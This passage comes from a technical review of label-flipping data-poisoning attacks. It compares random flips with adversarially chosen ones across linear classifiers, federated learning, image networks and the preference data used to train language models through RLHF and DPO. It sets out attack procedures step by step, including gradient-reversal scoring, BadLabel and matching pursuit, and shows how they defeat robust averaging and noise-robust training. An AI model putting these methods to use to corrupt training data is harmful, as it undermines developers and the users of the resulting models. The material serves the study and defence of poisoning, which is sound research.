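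The random flips also hurt the classes fairly evenly. Khan and Abusaqer report macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections and weights each class equally. For logistic regression on MNIST, it fell by 7.16 points when 20% of the labels were flipped, almost the same as the drop in accuracy.

### Greedy retraining on 100 examples

Paudice and colleagues measured the damage from chosen flips on a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is closer to a linear SVM than to logistic regression. They ran their greedy retraining attack on 10 random splits of three datasets, with 100 training examples in each split, and report how many times larger the average test error became after 20% of the labels were flipped. The last two columns below are calculated for two assumed starting errors.

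| Dataset | Features | Error multiplied by | Damage if clean error were 2% | Damage if clean error were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 30 | 2.8 | 3.6 points | 9 points |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 784 | 6.0 | 10 points | 25 points |
| Spambase | 54 | 4.5 | 7 points | 17.5 points |

Even the ranking of the datasets by damage is uncertain, because the damage depends on the starting error. If the classifier started at 10% error on BreastCancer and 2% on MNIST, the attack would have added 18 percentage points of error on BreastCancer and 10 on MNIST, although the multiple for MNIST is more than twice as large. Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart. An SVM that Koh and colleagues trained on all 13,007 of these images had an error of only 0.7%. A classifier trained on 100 images will do worse, but a low starting error probably explains part of the factor of 6.0.

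The lack of a random baseline matters more than usual here because the training sets are small. A linear classifier with 784 features can fit almost any labeling of 100 images, including one with 20 wrong labels, so random flips could also have done considerable damage.

### Turning the training gradient

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested both random and adversarially chosen flips on softmax regression, the multi-class form of logistic regression, which uses one set of weights per class to compute scores and turns the scores into probabilities. Each training step computes a gradient and moves the weights slightly against it. The attacker wants the gradient from the flipped labels, $\tilde g$, to agree as little as possible with the gradient from the correct labels, $g$.

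El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measure agreement by the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. For a batch of $N$ examples, it works out as

$$\langle g,\tilde g\rangle = \lVert g\rVert^2-\frac1N\sum_{\text{flipped } n}\Gamma_n,\qquad \Gamma_n=\langle g_c,x_n\rangle-\langle g_y,x_n\rangle.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of example $n$, $c$ is the wrong class it receives, and $g_c$ and $g_y$ are the parts of the clean gradient that belong to those two classes. A clean training step would increase the lead of the correct class over the wrong one, on that example, by $\Gamma_n$ times the step size. The attacker therefore flips the examples on which this increase would be largest.

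In each round the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. For every example within reach, compute the score for each wrong label and keep the highest.
2. Sort the examples by that score.
3. Flip from the top until the budget runs out or the scores are no longer positive.

Suppose an example belongs to class 1, and its inner products with the three parts of the clean gradient are −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The score is 0.7 for relabeling it as class 2 and 1.1 for relabeling it as class 3, so the attacker would choose class 3. If the best score for another example is 0.5, the attacker would flip the first example instead of that one.

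This choice is optimal for a single round because each flip lowers the inner product by its own $\Gamma_n/N$, whatever the other flips are. Replacing a chosen example with a lower-scoring one can therefore only weaken the attack. The attacker doesn't need to search through combinations of flips, as an attacker on the finished model would, because within one round the weights have not yet changed in response to the flips. The proof assumes that the server averages the gradients, and it covers one step at a time.

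By the same formula, if the chosen scores add up to more than $N\lVert g\rVert^2$, the inner product is negative and a small enough step increases the loss on correct labels. As the clean gradient gets shorter, the scores shrink in proportion to its length, but $\lVert g\rVert^2$ shrinks with the square of its length. Halving the gradient's length therefore roughly halves the number of flips needed to reverse a step. A small budget may do little in the first rounds, when the clean gradient is long, but still keep the model from getting close to its best weights.

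El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared the attack with random flips on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The chosen flips reduced accuracy substantially more than the same number of random ones.

In an earlier draft of the paper, attacks that flipped 5% of the labels lowered ten-class accuracy by 10–19%, averaged over six runs. If these are percentage points, the damage is at or above 10 points, the most that 5% flips could do to a learner that minimizes the number of training errors and has plentiful data. Softmax regression has no such limit. Accuracy under attack also varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 2 points for two classes and 10 for ten. If that is the spread between runs, the ten-class averages have a standard error of about 4 points.

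Subtracting the 2.40 points that logistic regression lost to 5% random flips in Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment gives, at best, a rough estimate of the gap: at least 7 or 8 points. The estimate is rough because they used 8,000 training images and one fixed set of flips, whereas the earlier draft used all 60,000 images and new flips in every epoch. The matched baseline is a sounder guide to the direction of the gap.

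Scaling the pixels can also change the gap. A score is an inner product, so it grows with both the length of $x$ and its alignment with the gradient. Without normalization, a few images with large pixel values can dominate the ranking even if their direction is less useful. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that this can reduce the advantage of chosen flips over random ones in some settings.

A second version of the attack steers the weights toward a chosen bad model instead of only opposing the clean gradient. The attacker replaces $g$ in the scores with the direction from the current weights to those of the target model. For ten classes, the earlier draft used a target trained with every label moved to the next class, so that every 3 was labeled as a 4. The targeted attack's results varied less than those of the untargeted attack, probably because the flips kept pushing the weights toward the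 same place.

### Access to more examples

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker often did more damage with wider access at the same overall budget, and the scores explain why. Suppose the attacker may flip 500 labels in a two-class training batch of 10,000 examples, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Examples within reach | Share of those the attacker may flip | Total score of the best flips |
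|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 1,530 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1,380 |
| 2,500 | 20% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 900 |
| 500 | 100% | 540 |

Random flips would have a total score of 500 in every row. An attacker who can reach only 500 examples has almost no choice of which to flip, and beats random flips only by not flipping the 80 or so with negative scores, where a flip would help training. An attacker who can reach every example flips the 5% with the highest scores, for three times the effect of random flips. The first increases in access help most. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples within reach adds 360 to the total, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 150.

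The advantage of chosen flips also depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores were all equal, chosen flips would do no more damage than random ones in any row.

### Flips chosen anew each round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker can choose new flips in every round, which makes it more powerful than one who can corrupt a stored dataset only once. This threat model suits federated learning, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them, because a dishonest participant can change labels at any time. It is a poor description of an annotator who mislabels images before training starts.

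A fixed set of flips pulls the weights of a logistic regression in one constant direction, and training settles where the correct labels balance that pull. An attacker who chooses new flips each round can change the direction of the pull as the model changes, and can spread it over different examples.

An attacker with access to all the data could repeat the same flips in every round, so the best attack that can choose new flips each round is at least as harmful as the best fixed one. The greedy scoring rule has no such guarantee, because it is optimal only one step ahead. If it kept selecting the same examples and training ran to convergence, logistic regression would end up with the same weights as if those labels had been wrong from the start. Any extra damage must come from flips that keep changing or from training that stops early. One could measure this extra damage by saving the flips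 from a late round and training a new model on that fixed dataset.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't see the model's weights during training could train a substitute model on accessible examples and use it to score flips. They expect this approach to be less effective.

### A two-layer network and robust averaging

The last layer of a neural network is a softmax regression whose features are the outputs of the layer before it, so an attacker can score flips with the same formula by replacing $x$ with those outputs. But the flips also change the gradients of the earlier layers. The score leaves out that effect, so the proof that the top-scoring flips are the best choice doesn't cover the whole network. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tried the method on a plain two-layer network and found it highly effective there too.

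They then replaced the server's average with two rules meant to limit the influence of dishonest participants. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value submitted for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest 10% of the values for each weight and averages the rest. Although the scoring rule assumes ordinary averaging, the attack still worked against both, and its effect approached that of Little-is-Enough, an attack that submits made-up gradients.

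In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's version of Little-is-Enough, 100 participants each hold 16 examples. The dishonest ones take the average honest gradient and shift every coordinate by three standard deviations, against its sign. No choice of labels gives an attacker that much freedom, so coming close to this attack is a strong result for label flips. But the two budgets count different things. At 10%, the gradient attacker controls 10 of the 100 participants, while a label attacker who flips 20% of the labels within reach needs access to half the data for the same budget. The median also needs an honest majority, and a trimmed mean that discards 10% at each end isn't designed for more than 10% dishonest participants. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested budgets of up to 45%.

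Flipped labels are also hard to detect from the size of the gradients. With normalized images, the attacker's gradients were on average 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, across both datasets and both kinds of model. A server that shortens unusually long gradients would leave almost all of the attack intact.

### Flipped emails and invented ones

Koh and colleagues found a much weaker effect from chosen flips when they attacked a linear classifier with the hinge loss on the Enron spam data. An adapted version of ALFA with a budget of 3% raised the test error by only 2 percentage points. Two of their own attacks, which also change the features, raised it from 2.9% to 18.3% and 22.5%.

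The adapted attack had less power than the original. ALFA, as Xiao and colleagues define it, flips existing training labels, but Koh and colleagues let attackers only add examples. Their version picked test emails, flipped the labels and added the mislabeled emails to the 4,137 clean training emails. At 3%, it adds 124 emails and leaves every correct label in place. For a learner that minimizes the number of training errors, this has about the same effect as flipping 1.5% of the labels, far below the 20% that Paudice and colleagues allowed.

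The developer also filtered the data before training. Koh and colleagues tested each attack against five filters, one at a time, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. One filter removed emails far from the average of their labeled class, and another removed the emails that were fitted worst by a model trained on all the data. Both are likely to remove an obvious spam email labeled "legitimate", which is also the kind of flip that shifts a linear classifier the most. Koh and colleagues designed their own attacks to get past the filters, whereas ALFA doesn't account for them.

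Two points is not a poor result compared with the most that a learner that minimizes the number of errors could lose. With plentiful data, adding 3% of examples could cause such a learner to lose at most 3 points, whatever the examples' features, because a rule that got more than an extra 3% of the clean emails wrong would fit the combined data worse than the correct rule does. The invented emails did five to six and a half times that much damage because the hinge loss doesn't count errors, and because the classifier uses 5,116 word counts and so has more weights than training emails.

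Changing the features helps so much because the attacker can make all the poisoned points pull the model in the same direction. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, two distinct invented points, one in each class, can achieve whatever a more varied set could, if the filter's limits are fixed and the allowed points in each class form a convex set. The attacker can then submit many near-copies of those two points. The sum of 124 vectors of equal length is 124 times as long as one of them if they all point in the same direction, but only about 11 times as long if they are all at right angles to one another. Real emails with flipped labels fall somewhere between, since they share some words and differ in many others.

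Koh and colleagues still used flipped labels to design the invented emails. To find a bad model to aim for, they trained classifiers on the clean data plus up to 33 copies of selected test emails with wrong labels, far more than the budget allowed. They then searched for a small number of invented emails that would make training produce nearly the same weights.

Their work also gives a reason to doubt that stronger regularization always protects a linear classifier. Regularization limits the effect of any one example, but it also makes the model less able to fit a small group of poisoned points. Under the hinge loss, a point stops contributing to the gradient once the model fits it with enough margin, so points that the model can't fit keep affecting the weights.

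## Neural networks

Deep neural networks often tolerate random flips well if training stops early, but chosen flips do much more damage. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, flipped 40% of the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a standard image network on the result. Its test accuracy peaked at 79.9% with random flips and 58.8% with chosen ones, a gap of 21 points. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 9 points because the network had fitted the random flips too.

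### Why networks fit scattered wrong labels last

If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset flip at random, then among images that look alike, 60% still have the correct label and about 4.4% have each of the wrong ones. A training step averages the gradients of many examples, so the pull toward the correct class is more than 13 times as strong as the pull toward any single wrong class. The network therefore soon links the features that these images share to the correct class. Fitting a wrong label as well takes longer, because the network has to learn details that distinguish one image from similar images, and only that image's own gradient pushes it to do so.

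In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled examples to the MNIST digits for every correctly labeled one, and their network still reached more than 90% accuracy. If the random labels fall evenly on all ten classes, about 89% of the labels are wrong, just under the 90% at which, in theory, the correct label stops being the most common.

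Networks eventually fit scattered wrong labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels. The networks reached zero training error but failed on test data. The survey infers that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because completely random labels leave no correct majority for the network to learn first.

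Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 60% random label flips. Its accuracy rose to 69.8%, then fell to 41.4% as it fitted the wrong labels.

### How BadLabel chooses its flips

BadLabel chooses both the examples to flip and the wrong label for each. The attacker starts with a table $z$ that has a row for every training example and a column for every class, with a 1 under the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then trains a network on the correct labels and updates the table after each epoch:

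$$z \leftarrow z-\alpha\,\nabla_Y\,\ell\bigl(Y,f_t(X)\bigr).$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs, $Y$ holds the correct labels, also as ones and zeros, $f_t$ is the network at epoch $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_j Y_j\log p_j$, the gradient for class $j$ is $-\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the network's probability for that class. Each update therefore adds $\alpha\log p_j$ to that class's entry, and the entries for the least likely classes fall fastest.

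This invented example has three classes and a step size of 0.1:

| Image | Class | Probability | Entry before | Entry after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | Cat | 0.9000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| | Dog | 0.0999 | 0 | −0.23 |
| | Truck | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Unclear cat | Cat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| | Dog | 0.4 | 0 | −0.09 |
| | Truck | 0.1 | 0 | −0.23 |

After the last epoch, the attacker ranks the examples by the lowest entry in their rows. The attacker flips them in that order until the budget runs out, and gives each one the label of its lowest entry. In the example, the typical cat comes first and becomes a truck. (The full method also rescales the table after every epoch.)

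Adding up many epochs makes the choice depend less on the network's state at any one point in training. Zhang and colleagues used 120 epochs of training with an 18-layer network for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

All of these losses come from a network trained on correct labels. The attacker never trains on the flipped labels to measure the damage they do, so BadLabel does not account for how the flips will change the decision boundary. ALFA's first round has the same limitation.

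### Accuracy under random and chosen flips

Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on labels with random, instance-dependent or BadLabel flips. The random flips are symmetric. The instance-dependent flips imitate human mistakes and mostly affect examples near the boundaries between classes. The first table gives the best test accuracy in any epoch, in percent, and the difference in damage between BadLabel and random flips, in percentage points.

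| Best epoch | Flips | Random | Instance-dependent | BadLabel | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.21 | 85.42 | 76.76 | 8.45 |
| | 40% | 79.90 | 78.93 | 58.79 | 21.11 |
| | 60% | 69.79 | 68.97 | 39.64 | 30.15 |
| | 80% | 43.00 | 55.34 | 17.80 | 25.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 61.41 | 70.06 | 56.75 | 4.66 |
| | 40% | 51.21 | 62.48 | 35.42 | 15.79 |
| | 60% | 38.82 | 53.21 | 17.70 | 21.12 |
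| | 80% | 19.89 | 45.77 | 6.03 | 13.86 |

The second table gives the average over the last ten epochs.

| End of training | Flips | Random | Instance-dependent | BadLabel | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 82.55 | 85.23 | 75.31 | 7.24 |
| | 40% | 64.79 | 74.06 | 55.72 | 9.07 |
| | 60% | 41.43 | 52.22 | 35.66 | 5.77 |
| | 80% | 17.20 | 28.04 | 13.44 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 61.17 | 69.94 | 56.30 | 4.87 |
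| | 40% | 46.27 | 62.32 | 34.90 | 11.37 |
| | 60% | 27.01 | 52.55 | 17.05 | 9.96 |
| | 80% | 9.27 | 40.45 | 4.18 | 5.09 |

The stopping point matters most at high flip rates. With 60% flips on CIFAR-10, the gap is 30 points at the best epoch and 6 at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues chose the best epoch by accuracy on clean test labels, which a real developer may not have. A developer who stops training early using imperfect validation labels would probably see a gap of between 6 and 30 points.

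The budget ratio changes in the same way. By linear interpolation between the measured points, 20% BadLabel flips do as much damage as about 46% random flips at the best epoch, a ratio of 2.3. At the end of training, they do as much damage as about 28% random flips, a ratio of 1.4.

At the end of training on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, the network's accuracy is within 5 points of the share of labels that are still correct. The one-nearest-neighbor rule would do about the same. By fitting every label, the network has lost most of its tolerance to random flips.

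BadLabel lowers accuracy by roughly one point for each percent of labels flipped. Zhang and colleagues don't give the accuracy without flips, which isn't needed to calculate the gap between random and chosen flips, but Lu and colleagues reached 94.95% with a similar 18-layer network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels. Compared with that figure, BadLabel lowers accuracy by about 20, 39, 59 and 82 points at the four flip rates. A network would lose that much if it learned the flipped regions as labeled and got everything else right. This loss is about half of what the same number of flips could in theory cause in a learner that minimizes training errors.

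The flips also harm a network that the attacker didn't use to choose them. A 40-layer DenseNet, which has a different design, had best-epoch gaps of 10.5, 25.9, 35.4 and 35.8 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with 60% flips, an 18-layer network reached 97.1% accuracy after random flips and 45.7% after BadLabel, a gap of 51 points.

Instance-dependent flips did less damage than random flips on CIFAR-100 at every rate, but far more on MNIST. With 60% of the MNIST labels flipped this way, the network's best accuracy was 53.8%.

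Zhang and colleagues repeated the BadLabel runs five times, and the standard deviation was at most 1.5 points for the best epoch and 0.3 for the end of training. They don't give the spread for the other kinds of flips, so the smallest gaps in the tables are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

### When wrong labels come first

BadLabel reverses the usual order of learning, in which networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones by the fifth epoch. By the tenth, the two sets of losses were nearly indistinguishable.

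This is probably because BadLabel flips the images that a network finds easiest. It gives each one the label the network considers least likely, so similar images are likely to get the same wrong label. If typical cats are labeled "truck", for example, the features they share predict "truck", and most of the cats that keep their correct label are unusual ones. BadLabel thus makes the wrong labels more consistent than the correct ones, and a network learns consistent patterns first, whether or not the labels are right.

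Early stopping hardly helps against adversarially chosen flips. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the best epoch instead of the last raises accuracy by 15 points after 40% random flips, but by only 3 points after 40% BadLabel flips.

The reversal also defeats many training methods designed for wrong labels, because they assume that low-loss examples are correctly labeled. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. DivideMix sorts the examples into two groups by loss and uses the high-loss group as unlabeled data. ProMix also selects examples that it treats as clean. This table gives best-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10, with random flips before the slash and BadLabel after it.

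| Training method | 20% flips | 40% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 / 76.8 | 79.9 / 58.8 | 69.8 / 39.6 |
| Co-teaching | 89.2 / 80.4 | 84.8 / 56.8 | 58.3 / 14.4 |
| DivideMix | 96.2 / 84.8 | 95.1 / 58.4 | 94.8 / 28.4 |
| ProMix | 97.4 / 95.0 | 97.0 / 48.4 | 90.8 / 24.9 |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.5 / 92.1 | 94.8 / 86.7 | 94.3 / 76.5 |

DivideMix almost eliminates the damage from random flips, even when 60% of labels are flipped. But with 60% BadLabel flips, it does 11 points worse than standard training, probably because it keeps many of the wrong labels and discards correct ones. Its damage gap is 66 points, more than twice that of standard training. At 20%, ProMix loses only 2 points more to BadLabel than to random flips, but it collapses at 40%, so testing only at 20% would have made it look safe.

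Human labeling mistakes did much less harm than BadLabel and only slightly more than random flips. Zhang and colleagues also trained DivideMix on a version of CIFAR-10 with human annotators' labels, 40.2% of which are wrong, and it reached 92.6% accuracy. It reached 95.1% after 40% random flips and 58.4% after BadLabel.

Robust DivideMix, Zhang and colleagues' own method, uses another difference between wrong and correct labels. It shifts every label a small step in the direction that raises its loss, and early in training the wrong labels' losses rise more. The method does well in the table, but they used a different step size for each BadLabel flip rate. With 60% BadLabel flips, the step size they used for random flips gave 45.3% accuracy instead of 76.5%. A developer who doesn't know what kind of flips the data contain could easily pick the wrong step size.

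### Choosing the example and choosing the label

Zhang and colleagues measured only the combined effect of choosing which examples to flip and choosing their wrong labels. To separate the two, they would have needed one run that gives random wrong labels to the examples BadLabel chose, and another that gives randomly chosen examples the wrong labels BadLabel would assign.

The effects of choosing which examples to flip and which wrong labels to give them depend on each other. In the earlier ten-class example, an attacker who chose the examples but left the wrong labels random would do about 10 points of damage instead of almost 20, because making the model misclassify a class would take flipping more than 90% of its labels instead of just over half. The choice of label therefore matters most when the attacker can flip more than half, but not almost all, of the labels in a group of similar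 images.

The asymmetric flips in the BadLabel experiments follow a fixed pattern of wrong labels and ignore the individual image, so they look like a partial test. At a nominal 40% on CIFAR-10, the network's best accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 79.9% after random flips. However, the usual version of this scheme flips labels in only five of the ten classes, so a nominal 40% changes 20% of all labels. Even if 40% of the labels in every class were flipped, the correct label would keep its majority in each.

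Lingam and colleagues came closest to directly testing how much of the gap in damage between random and chosen flips comes from the choice of examples. In their graph networks, that choice alone accounted for little of the gap at 10% flips and somewhat less than half at 30%. It is unknown whether the same is true of image networks.

The choice of label also matters in the theory of very wide networks. In the exact certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, switching a label between the two leading classes changes the difference in their scores twice as much as a switch involving a third class.

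An older result seemed to show that networks barely react to label flips. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added 3% mislabeled examples to the training data, using one fixed rule to choose the wrong labels.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without the added examples | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 points |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 points |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 points |
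| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 points |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 94.95% | 0.16 points |

The attack reduced the number of test images that the two MNIST networks classified correctly by five and one, out of 10,000. Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks appear to be robust to label flip attacks. But their rule for choosing examples did not look for harmful ones, and adding mislabeled copies does less damage than flipping existing labels, so the result is better evidence about careless labeling than about a capable attacker.

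Later attacks that choose which examples to flip have done more harm. BadLabel is one, and the flips that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi chose for a two-layer network also did more damage than random ones. It's still unclear how much damage well-chosen flips would do to a deep network with only 3% of labels flipped. If BadLabel's rate of one point of accuracy lost per percent of labels flipped held, accuracy would fall by about 3 points, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test BadLabel below 20%.

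An attacker who cares about only one class can succeed by choosing just that class and the wrong label to give it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an attack that relabeled 48 trucks as cars, changing 0.5% of the training labels. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This attack would look harmless by the damage gap because trucks made up only about 3% of the training examples. If they are equally rare in the test set, misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

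At 3% of the data, there would be nearly 300 trucks, so relabeling 48 left about five in six with their correct label. The attack therefore worked without mislabeling most of the class. Oddly, relabeling 192 trucks instead of 48 didn't increase the share of trucks misclassified. The classifier may already have been poor at recognizing such a rare class.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers also train language models on preference labels. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A flip swaps the winner and the loser. Because each pair has only one possible wrong label, any difference in damage between random and chosen flips must come from which pairs are flipped.

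Most attacks on preference labels have a goal other than lowering accuracy. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tries to make a language model write longer answers. Among pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response, it flips those with the largest difference in length. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) flips pairs about one chosen topic, so that the reward model, which learns from the labels to score responses, gives wrong scores on that topic. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical study of attacks that add preference data, still listed attacks limited to flipping labels as future work.

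Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, then worked out how flips combine in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs. They studied a simple model that scores each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one, $\theta$ the weights and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the weights at the start of training. The loss on a pair is

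$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot v\bigr),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. This is logistic regression on the difference between two responses, so a flip again changes the gradient by a fixed vector, here $\beta v$. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip on the gradient before training starts.

Their matching-pursuit attack uses this to steer training toward a model of the attacker's choice:

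1. Compute the gradient of the clean loss at the target model. If the flips cancel this gradient, training will settle at the target.
2. Flip the pair whose shift lines up best with the part of the gradient that still needs canceling.
3. Subtract that shift and repeat until little is left or the budget runs out.

The published rule ranks pairs by the absolute value of the alignment, so it could select a flip that points in the wrong direction and increases the remainder. A reimplementation should keep the sign.

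In one test, Yang and colleagues planted 7 flips among 50 pairs, and the attack found all 7. This shows that the search can recover a solution known to exist, but not how many flips an arbitrary target would need. The test also didn't include random flips for comparison.

The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, made that comparison in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). They took 160,000 training pairs from a dataset of Reddit responses and used three methods to choose which 30% (48,000) to flip. The first chose pairs at random, and the second chose the pairs with the longest $v$, whose flips change the gradient most. The third used matching pursuit, with a target as far from the starting weights as the clean solution but in the opposite direction.

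The table shows how far the model's choices moved from those of a model trained on correct labels. For each of 5,000 new prompts, both models gave probabilities to the same 100 candidate responses. The measure is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The last column is for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips at a known rate.

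| Flips, 30% of pairs | KL divergence, ordinary DPO | KL divergence, corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of ten draws | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Largest effect on the gradient | 0.155 | 0.304 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.289 | 1.079 |

With ordinary DPO, flips chosen by matching pursuit produced seven times as much divergence as random flips. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights, so a factor of seven corresponds to a weight change about 2.6 times as large. These figures don't show how much more damage the chosen flips did, because the divergence measures how much the model changed, not how much worse its answers became.

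Matching pursuit outperformed flipping the pairs with the largest individual effects because it chose flips whose shifts point in similar directions, whereas large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Only 42% of the pairs that matching pursuit flipped were among the 30% with the largest effects.

The correction helps when flips are random but does harm when an attacker chooses them. At a flip rate of 30%, it adds a constant pull of 0.75 toward the response each label marks as better. An ordinary label's pull is at most 1 and fades as the model learns to fit the label. Under random flips, the extra pull from the correct labels outweighs the pull from the scattered wrong ones and compensates for the signal lost to the flips. If an attacker has chosen wrong labels that all pull in a harmful direction, the correction strengthens that pull and keeps it from fading away.

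Part of the difference between random and chosen flips may come from the features. About 22% of the training pairs had a $v$ of zero, so flipping them did nothing. Random selection would have used around 10,600 of its 48,000 flips on such pairs, while both attacks avoided them. The features cover only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt and response together, so when the prompt was long, the text was probably cut off before the two responses differed. A language model given the full responses would have fewer such pairs, and random flips might do more harm.

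The model in this experiment also had only 384 adjustable weights, applied to fixed text features. When a developer fine-tunes a whole language model, a flip's effect on the gradient changes as the weights change. Flips that the attacker chose before training could then become less effective, which would bring their damage closer to that of random flips.

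## Which flipped points account for the gap

Chosen flips do more damage than random ones mainly because they push the model in the same direction, while the pushes from random flips largely cancel out. Three rival explanations each fit some successful attacks but not others: that harmful flips lie near the decision boundary, where labels are easiest to get wrong; that they lie far from it, where a wrong label contradicts the model most; or that they fall on examples that each have a large influence on the model. Logistic regression is the best place to start because there the effect of a whole set of flips depends on a single vector.

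### What a flip does to logistic regression

Let $s_i$ be the correct label of example $i$, written as +1 or −1, and let $m_i = s_i\,w\cdot x_i$ be its score in the direction of that label. (The constant $b$ counts here as the weight of a feature that always equals 1.) The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$. A flip reverses the sign of $m_i$, and

$$\log(1+e^{m_i}) = \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + m_i.$$

The flip therefore adds $m_i$ to the loss and $s_i x_i$ to the gradient, and the change in the gradient doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Relabeling the earlier spam email, which the model rated 99% likely to be spam, changed its contribution to the weight update by $x$. Relabeling an email rated at 50% changes its contribution by the same amount, from $0.5x$ to $-0.5x$.

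With $n$ training examples and a set $F$ of flipped ones, the average training loss changes from $L(w)$ to

$$L(w) + w\cdot\delta,\qquad \delta = \frac1n\sum_{i\in F} s_i x_i.$$

This is exact. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) proves more generally that, for the logistic loss, the squared loss and several others, a linear classifier's training loss depends on the labels only through the average of label times features. Two sets of flips with the same $\delta$ therefore produce the same model, even if one set lies near the boundary and the other is spread out. The flipped points' distances from the boundary matter only through their total, because $w\cdot\delta$ is the sum of the flipped examples' scores divided by $n$.

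The approximation is in the estimate of how far the weights move. For a small $\delta$, they move by about $-H^{-1}\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

### Why random flips cancel

If a share $\eta$ of the labels flips at random, $\delta$ averages $\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $s_i x_i$ over the training set. Random flips therefore add a penalty equal to $\eta$ times the model's average score in the correct direction. This penalty mainly shrinks the weights and leaves the boundary roughly where it was.

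On real data, the effects of random flips mostly cancel, but not completely. Patrini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight small datasets and averaged 25 runs. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in each class, the test error changed by between −1 and +7 points, with an average rise of 2.6. Unequal flip rates did more harm because they also push the model toward one class. On one dataset, the error was 14% with 20% of the labels in each class flipped, and 45% with 20% of the negative labels and 49% of the positive labels flipped.

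An attacker can avoid the cancellation by picking a direction $u$ and flipping the examples with the largest values of $z_i = s_i\,u\cdot x_i$. Suppose these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker can flip 10% of the labels. The top tenth of the values averages 1.755, so the flips shift the mean gradient along $u$ by $0.1\times1.755$, or about 0.18. Random flips shift it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. That is 0.022 for 200 examples and 0.001 for 100,000, so the chosen shift is about 8 times the typical random shift in the small dataset and about 175 times in the large one.

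These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker fixes $u$ before seeing the data. Choosing the best direction for a particular sample would give a larger shift.
- The mean of $z_i$ is zero, so $u$ is at right angles to $\mu$. In other directions, random flips also have an average effect.
- The projection is normal. A uniform one with the same variance gives a shift of 0.16, and a feature that only takes the values −1 and +1 gives 0.10.
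- The figures describe a single direction. With 50 independent features and 200 examples, the random fluctuations in all directions together have a typical length of 0.16, so random flips can turn the boundary noticeably too.

### From gradient to accuracy

This example follows flipped labels through to the trained model, because a shift in the gradient isn't itself damage. Suppose the two classes are normal with unit variance in every direction, and their means lie 1.645 units from the boundary on opposite sides. The best possible accuracy is then 95%. The table shows what unpenalized logistic regression learns from unlimited data after each of four ways of flipping 10% of the labels. "Along" is the direction that joins the class means, and "across" is one direction perpendicular to it.

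| Flips | Gradient shift along | Gradient shift across | Weight along | Weight across | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 95% |
| Nearest-first | 0.01 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 95% |
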